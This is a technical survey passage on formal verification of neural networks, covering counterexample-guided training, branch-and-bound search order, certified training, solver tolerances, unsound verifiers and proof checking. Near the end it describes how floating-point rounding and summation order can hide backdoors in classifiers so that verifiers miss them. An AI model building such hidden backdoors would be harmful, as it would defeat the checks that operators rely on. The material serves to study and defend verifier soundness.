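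The violation threshold should be a stopping condition rather than a constraint. If the program requires a violation of at least 0.5 and has no solution, smaller violations may remain. With a stopping condition, the solver searches until it reaches the threshold or finds the largest violation, so the last call still proves that the network satisfies the rule.

Even after finding the best solution, the solver has to prove that no better one exists. In the MIPVerify run on the picture of a seven, this proof took about a quarter of the time. Using a threshold avoids the proof and possibly much of the search before it. The user can then no longer be certain of having the worst counterexample, but that certainty matters only for methods that differentiate the maximum.

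The order of the search also affects how soon a counterexample appears. Ordinary branch and bound often examines subproblems in the order it created them. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, which starts with the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. It gives priority to those in which the relaxation breaks the rule by a wide margin and those with many fixed neurons, where the relaxation is more accurate. In the paper's example, two subproblems have lower bounds of −2 and −1.8, and any value below zero would break the rule. Oliva explores the subproblem with the bound of −2 first and finds a counterexample there, which saves two bound calculations.

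On 690 verification problems about five image classifiers, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing tools on digits and up to 80 times faster on photographs. The largest gains came mainly from networks that broke the rule. This suits a training loop, where every check except the last finds a counterexample. When there is no counterexample, Oliva has to examine every remaining case, so the order in which it examines them makes little difference to the final proof.

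### Reusing the previous search tree

Retraining invalidates the bounds, but the previous list of splits still covers every possibility, because each neuron is either on or off whatever the weights are. Ugare and colleagues use this in IVAN, a tool for incremental verification, in which an earlier proof helps verify a changed network. IVAN starts from the final cases of the old search and computes new bounds for each. If a bound no longer proves the rule, IVAN splits that case further. The result is as exact as a search from scratch.

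In the example with four ReLUs, verifying a slightly changed network from scratch would again take nine bounds, while starting from the five final cases takes only five. IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the old bounds, which reduces the number to three. In tests, IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster on image classifiers and 3.8 times faster on the ACAS Xu networks.

Zhang and colleagues combined this method with searching the most suspicious cases first. Their tool, Olive, performed much better than IVAN when the changed network broke the rule and about equally well when it didn't. They also tested how similar the two networks have to be by setting a growing share of the weights to zero in two photo classifiers. The table gives the average speed relative to a search from scratch.

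| Weights removed | IVAN, first network | Olive, first network | IVAN, second network | Olive, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.79 | 2.85 |
| 1% | 1.73 | 2.86 | 1.78 | 3.40 |
| 3% | 1.69 | 2.71 | 1.84 | 2.85 |
| 7% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 12% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At 12%, reusing the tree made verification 30 to 50 times slower, presumably because the old splits no longer suited the new network. But both tools were still faster than a fresh search on two networks that classify digits, with 12% of their weights removed, so the limit varies between networks.

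Zhang and colleagues tested networks with removed or rounded weights, not networks retrained on counterexamples. A few small gradient steps may keep the networks similar enough, but retraining from random weights, as Zavatteri and colleagues did, almost certainly would not. A cautious user could run both kinds of search in parallel and stop when either finishes. This would at most double the computation and avoid the extreme slowdowns.

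### Training a network that is easier to verify

Training can also reduce the number of undecided neurons. In 2019, Xiao and three co-workers, including Tjeng, added the penalty −tanh(1 + l·u) for each neuron to the training loss, where l and u are the bounds on its sum. The product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron is undecided. For bounds of −2 and 1, the penalty is 0.76. If training raises the lower bound to −0.1, the penalty falls to −0.72, and at 0.5 it falls to −0.91. This made verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the speedup from setting many weights to zero. An exact solver still does the final check, so the proof is still exact, but the network has less freedom to fit its data.

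Certified training goes further and adds the bound on the output itself to the loss. Linear bound propagation and interval arithmetic compute this bound with simple operations on the weights, so training software can differentiate it. A bound below the rule's limit proves the rule without any search.

The drawback is that training has to correct the looseness of the bound as well as the real violations. Suppose training adjusts only the output weights of the three-neuron network, in small steps, until the bound on y reaches 0.8.

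| Training uses | Final output weights | Highest output for x below 0 | Highest output for x from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples from a solver | 0.8, 0.8, −1.04 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Best linear bounds | 0.4, 0.8, −1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0, 0.8, −1 | 0.8 | 0 |

All three networks obey the rule, but interval arithmetic removes the first neuron's contribution entirely. It assumes that neurons 1 and 2 can reach their maximums at the same time, so it requires twice the first weight plus the second weight to be at most 0.8. In a real training run, the ordinary loss would discourage such a large change, and training could adjust the hidden layer to tighten the bounds.

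### Bound penalties for power grids

The group that developed the sampling method for power grids has since moved from mixed-integer programs to such penalties. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) consider mixed-integer programs unsuitable for the training loop because large networks need too many binary variables and realistic grid equations are nonlinear. Their earlier method was also slow because it had to solve optimization problems during training.

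One kind of network predicts each generator's power and voltage from the demand at each node. The other predicts the voltage at every node, and simple formulas then give the currents and each generator's power. Each network has three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons, several times more than the 60 ReLUs in the earlier study.

The loss contains an upper bound on the violation of each limit, computed with CROWN. Each voltage or current has two components, a and b, and its size is √(a² + b²), which linear bounds cannot represent directly. Giraud and colleagues replace this formula with the larger component plus 0.414 times the smaller one. The result is never too low and at most about 8% too high. For components of 3 and 4, it is 5.24 instead of 5. They also use linear functions to bound the products of voltages and currents from above and below.

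For the networks that predict voltages, training starts with 50 passes through the data without the penalty, because a bad network would have very loose bounds. Training then adds penalties on voltages and currents, and after 300 passes it adds penalties on generator power. This order helps because the bounds on power depend on those for voltage and current. After 500 passes, training sets half the weights to zero, which tightens the bounds further.

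After training, Giraud and colleagues used the full α,β-CROWN verifier to narrow down the worst violation by testing different thresholds, with a time limit of 100 to 300 seconds. The table shows violations of the generators' power limits by the networks that predict voltages, in "per unit", the standard relative scale for power grids. The first number in each pair is for ordinary training and the second is for training with the penalty.

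| Grid | Worst violation in 5,000 tests | Verified upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes | 0.10 / 0.30 | 68.89 / 0.73 |
| 118 nodes | 1.21 / 1.48 | 70.98 / 2.32 |
| 300 nodes | 3.80 / 3.70 | 171.85 / 17.20 |
| 793 nodes | 0.75 / 0.76 | 3,820 / 4.66 |

The true worst violation lies between the two columns. The penalty lowered the verified limit by a factor of 10 to 820, but the worst violations in the tests barely fell and sometimes rose. The networks are clearly much easier to verify. It is less certain that their actual worst behaviour has improved, because the limits for the ordinary networks are so loose. An exact solver could settle this if it ran to completion.

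With the penalty, networks that predict generator power took 0.9 to 1.01 times as long to train as without it. Those that predict voltages took 1.12 to 1.42 times as long, which meant 28 hours instead of 20 for the largest grid. The penalty also reduced accuracy on that grid, where the match between predicted and actual active power demand at individual nodes fell from 89.5% to 84.9%.

Only some of the limits, such as those on line currents in the 57-node grid, passed verification completely. For the others, the method gives an upper bound on the violation but no counterexample to train on.

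### Barrier certificates without a separate check

Another recent method, presented in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026), uses bounds to replace the loop. It trains a function B that separates a system's starting states from its unsafe states. B must be positive at every unsafe state and zero or less at every starting state. Wherever B is zero, it must be falling as the system moves, so the system can't cross into the unsafe side.

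Suppose a system has one variable x that changes at the rate −x, starts between 0 and 1, and is unsafe between 2 and 3. The function B = x − 1.5 meets all three conditions. It is at least 0.5 at the unsafe states and at most −0.5 at the starting states, and it changes at the rate −1.5 where it is zero, at x = 1.5. The function x − 2.2 fails the first condition because it equals −0.2 at the unsafe state x = 2.

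The training method computes bounds for whole sets of states instead of testing individual points:

1. Compute a lower bound on B over the unsafe states and an upper bound over the starting states.
2. Split the state space repeatedly and discard every part in which B cannot be zero.
3. For each remaining part, compute an upper bound on the rate at which B changes.
4. Add up the amounts by which these bounds miss their conditions, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

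If the total is zero, the bounds prove all three conditions, and training stops without a further check. The third condition is the hardest because the set of states where B is zero changes whenever the weights change.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared this set-based method with FOSSIL, a tool by Edwards and co-workers that alternates between training and checking. They tried 13 systems with ten random starting networks each. The set-based method succeeded every time, while FOSSIL sometimes failed on three systems. The table shows six of the 13.

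| System | Variables | Set-based training (s) | FOSSIL (s) | FOSSIL's rounds | FOSSIL's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Polynomial | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 100% |
| Peruffo (4D) | 4 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 4.9 | 100% |
| Peruffo (6D) | 6 | 3.1 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 70% |
| Peruffo (8D) | 8 | 1.0 | 47.7 | 17.4 | 80% |
| Ratschan (9D) | 9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 100% |

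Set-based training was faster on nine of the 13 systems, although FOSSIL ran on a more powerful processor. The advantage was greatest where FOSSIL needed many rounds. When FOSSIL's first or second network passed the check, there was little repeated work to avoid, and on the exponential system FOSSIL was far faster.

The results provide little evidence about larger networks. For eight of the 13 systems, the network was only a single linear layer, and the others had at most ten neurons per hidden layer. The method also needs suitable settings. On the exponential system, one network design succeeded in 90% of runs with one way of splitting the state space, in 40% with another, and in none with two others.

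The time per training step grows in proportion to the number of parts left after splitting, but a complicated boundary may need a great many parts. If the total stays above zero, the user can't tell whether B is wrong or the bounds are too loose. An exact solver, if it finished, would either prove the conditions or return a state where one of them fails.

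## What a verified result covers

After training, engineers rely on the verifier's result that no counterexample remains. However, the solver uses rounded numbers, and its result applies directly only to a set of constraints, not to the program or machine that uses the network.

### Tolerances and large constants

Because of rounding, solvers accept solutions that slightly violate a constraint. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, by default a constraint may be off by 0.000001, and an integer variable counts as whole if it is within 0.00001 of a whole number. Both limits are absolute, so they stay the same whatever unit a quantity is measured in.

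The limit for integer variables matters in the big-M encoding, where h ≤ u·z should force a neuron's output to zero when z = 0. If u is 1,000,000, the solver can set z to 0.00001, treat it as 0, and let a neuron that should be off output 10. With u = 1,000, the output can reach only 0.01. The true bound for the first neuron in the three-neuron network is u = 2, which limits the output to 0.00002.

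Suppose a user gives all three neurons bounds of −1,000,000 and 1,000,000. At x = −1, neuron 1 could then output 10 instead of 0, and neuron 2 could output 11 instead of 1. The solver could report y = 26.5, although the network outputs 1.5.

Gurobi advises users to choose the smallest M that the problem allows, which is another reason to compute tight bounds. If M must still be large, an indicator constraint may give more accurate solutions but often takes longer to solve. Users can also reduce the integer tolerance to as little as one billionth. This shrinks the error without removing it, and may slow the solver down significantly, according to Gurobi's *IntFeasTol*. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* describes a separate setting for the same problem, which is off by default.

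Very small tolerances may also lead Gurobi to conclude falsely that a problem has no solution, according to AIMMS's *GUROBI MIP Integrality*. In verification, that would be a false proof, which is worse than the false counterexamples the user was trying to avoid.

The solver can return either answer for a rule that holds or fails by a tiny amount. For example, no number satisfies both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰, but x = 0 satisfies both within the tolerance. Gurobi doesn't specifically search for such solutions, so the result can depend on the algorithm or on whether presolve is on. For suspicious cases, Gurobi recommends reducing the constraint tolerance to 10⁻⁹ and solving again.

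Chen and colleagues took similar precautions in their search for Lyapunov functions. They set all three of Gurobi's tolerances to 10⁻⁹ and accepted a function only if its largest change from one step to the next was below −10⁻⁸. As with dReal, they had to leave out a small area around the equilibrium.

### False counterexamples and false proofs

Running the network on a reported counterexample exposes a false one, such as the output of 26.5 above. But when the solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, there is no input to test, and the training loop ends without any further search.

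Comparing several verifiers helps only if one of them finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 verification competition in which no tool found a counterexample for a set of vision transformers, a type of image network. Marabou reported every one as verified, but those results later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou and colleagues therefore built networks with known counterexamples that are hard to find. They generated random inputs with random labels and, for half of the inputs, chose a nearby point where the network should give the wrong answer. They trained the networks to give the wrong answer at these points by a small margin and to resist gradient attacks everywhere else.

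The two goals conflict, and correcting the network at one point often broke it at another. Each training step therefore included up to 300 recent attack points for every input. When the researchers used only the latest point, training produced no hidden counterexamples in any of the four settings tested. This is some evidence for keeping old counterexamples when retraining a network to satisfy a rule.

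The researchers then ran stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and discarded every counterexample those attacks found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. A verifier that returns "verified" for any of these cases must have a bug.

Three well-known tools did so:

- **α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT** gave false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values with its average. Both tools use the same software library to compute bounds, and it wrongly assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers have fixed the bug.
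- **The 2023 version of Marabou** gave false proofs for a network with tanh neurons and for both vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, but the cause is unknown.

Since α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared the faulty code, their agreement was not independent evidence.

No tool gave a false proof for the benchmark's fully connected ReLU networks or its ordinary convolutional ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because the benchmark can miss large errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four networks. The first false proof appeared only after they shrank the tools' bounds by 26% to 50%, or made the tools skip a random 38% to 45% of new subproblems. The tools also had just 100 seconds per question, and a tool that runs out of time can't give a false proof.

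### Proofs that another program can check

An alternative to testing a verifier is to have it produce a proof for each answer. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) changed Marabou to record a proof whenever it finds no counterexample. The proof is a tree with the same shape as the search. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers, one for each equation. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding them gives a single equation that no values within the bounds can satisfy. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

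For example, a proof that the three-neuron network never outputs 1.6 or more could split on neuron 1:

- **Off:** h1 = 0, so y − 1.5·h2 + h3 = 0. But y is at least 1.6, h2 is at most 1 and h3 is at least 0, so the left side is at least 0.1.
- **On:** h1 = x and neuron 2 is off, so y = x − h3, which can be written as y + (h3 − (x − 1)) = 1. A ReLU's output is never below its sum, so the bracket is never negative and the left side is at least 1.6.

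Finding the right splits and multipliers is the hard part. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, that each bound is justified and that the arithmetic is right. It needs no division, which makes it less prone to rounding errors.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 113 questions about the ACAS Xu networks for which Marabou found no counterexample. The proofs had 1.46 million branch ends, and the check failed at 77 of them, which affected 16 of the questions. The SMT solver cvc5 then confirmed, in under 20 seconds each, that none of the 77 contained a counterexample, so Marabou's answers were right despite the errors in its recorded proofs.

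Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original search. The full slowdown is larger, because the researchers had to turn off the parts of Marabou's bound tightening that couldn't yet produce proofs. Marabou also simplified each problem before it started recording, so checking the proof would not reveal an error made at that stage.

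Proofs can also become very large, since their size depends on the number of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a complete proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove facts that the verifier derived but that aren't necessary for the proof. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and checking 30% to 88% faster, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

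The checker can have bugs too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker is part of Marabou, and argues that a checker should ideally be proven correct. Isac and colleagues knew of only one neural network proof checker that had been proven correct when they presented PICID, and that checker doesn't support some basic optimizations that verifiers use. PICID instead writes its proofs in a standard format for SMT solvers that an existing checker can read, and more than 99% of them passed.

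### The network that actually runs

Even a correct proof usually applies to a network that calculates with exact numbers. A computer rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were early to show that such differences can defeat a verified result. They attacked image classifiers that MIPVerify had checked with Gurobi:

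1. Dim a picture until the verifier can only just prove that the classifier is robust around it.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the classifier closest to a wrong answer.
3. Make tiny random changes to the resulting picture, of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, until rounding errors tip the classifier into the wrong answer.

They tested the attack on 32 pictures from each of two datasets, with five ways of running the network in PyTorch, a common software library. It succeeded in 16 of 160 cases on handwritten digits and 66 of 160 on photographs. These pictures were far from typical, because the first step had reduced the safety margin to almost zero.

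Retraining with a violation loss can produce equally small margins. In the earlier example, training ended with an output weight of 0.8 for neuron 2 and a highest output of exactly 0.8. The 32-bit floating-point number nearest to 0.8 is about 0.800000012, so a network deployed with that weight would break the rule y ≤ 0.8 at x = −1. Training to a limit of 0.79 would avoid this.

A margin doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses the weights, because such an attacker can magnify rounding errors to any size, as Jia and Rinard show. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to hide backdoors in networks. One of their neurons computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They connected it to a digit classifier so that one of the two values made the classifier give wrong answers, and its accuracy fell from 98.11%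 to 0.11%.

Other backdoors react to the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can change with the hardware, the software or the number of pictures it processes at once. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier with such a backdoor, using the same weights throughout.

| Software and hardware | One picture at a time (%) | Ten at a time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11 | 0.11 |
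| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11 | 98.11 |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11 | 0.11 |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11 | 98.11 |

All ten verifier configurations that Szász and colleagues tested detected this backdoor but missed both the one that depends on precision and the hardest of the order-based ones. That order-based backdoor, however, did not switch on in any of the eight environments in the table.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still be checking a different network from the one that runs. Szász and colleagues expect reliable verification to require a computer that always performs operations in the same order, and a verifier that matches its order, precision and rounding. Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting weights and neuron outputs to a coarse grid, so that rounding to the grid removes any small errors. Engineers who train their own network don't face a hidden backdoor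 of this kind, but they still need to watch for small margins.

### The model and the rule

In robotics, the constraints also describe how the robot moves, and they may describe this less accurately than they describe the controller. In Dai and colleagues' 3D quadrotor example, the network that predicts the next state had a mean squared error of about 0.0001, roughly a hundred times higher than in their other examples. A more accurate network would have been too large for the mixed-integer solver.

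In the simulations they show, the Lyapunov function always fell when the predicting network determined the drone's motion, as the proof requires. When they simulated the original equations of motion, it sometimes rose. The drone still reached its goal every time, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will under those equations. To cover them, the proof would need a limit on the prediction error at every state, and the function would have to fall for every next state within that limit. A mean squared error can't serve as this limit because it is an average. Whether such a proof held for a real drone would still depend on how well the equations describe it.

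The guarantee of reaching the goal can also cover less than the verified region. Dai and colleagues check the Lyapunov conditions throughout a box, but a drone that starts near the edge could leave the box, and the proof doesn't cover what happens outside. They therefore use another mixed-integer program to find the lowest value of the Lyapunov function V on the edge of the box. The guarantee covers only the states in the box where V is no higher than this value. For the pendulum, this region was small.

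A network can satisfy a rule without being useful. For example, a network that outputs 0 for every input satisfies y ≤ 0.8. A proof of one ACAS Xu rule covers only the distances, angles and speeds the rule specifies, and assumes the aircraft's sensors measure them correctly.

The usual robustness rule for images also assumes that every picture within the pixel limit should get the original label. That may be wrong when a few changes turn a badly written 4 into something a person would read as a 9. Afzal (2026), in *From Counterexamples to Confidence*, found that a significant number of the counterexamples from leading verifiers are false positives, and attributed them to the rule itself.

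Afzal proposes rules that take the network's confidence into account. In one example, a network recognized an airplane with 91% confidence, and a change of 0.007 per pixel made it answer "automobile" with only 22% confidence. This violates the standard rule but not a rule that forbids only confident mistakes, which the verifier could prove for the same picture. The standard rule can also be too lenient, because it allows small changes that sharply reduce the network's confidence without changing its answer. This happened with some pictures of ships, horses and deer.
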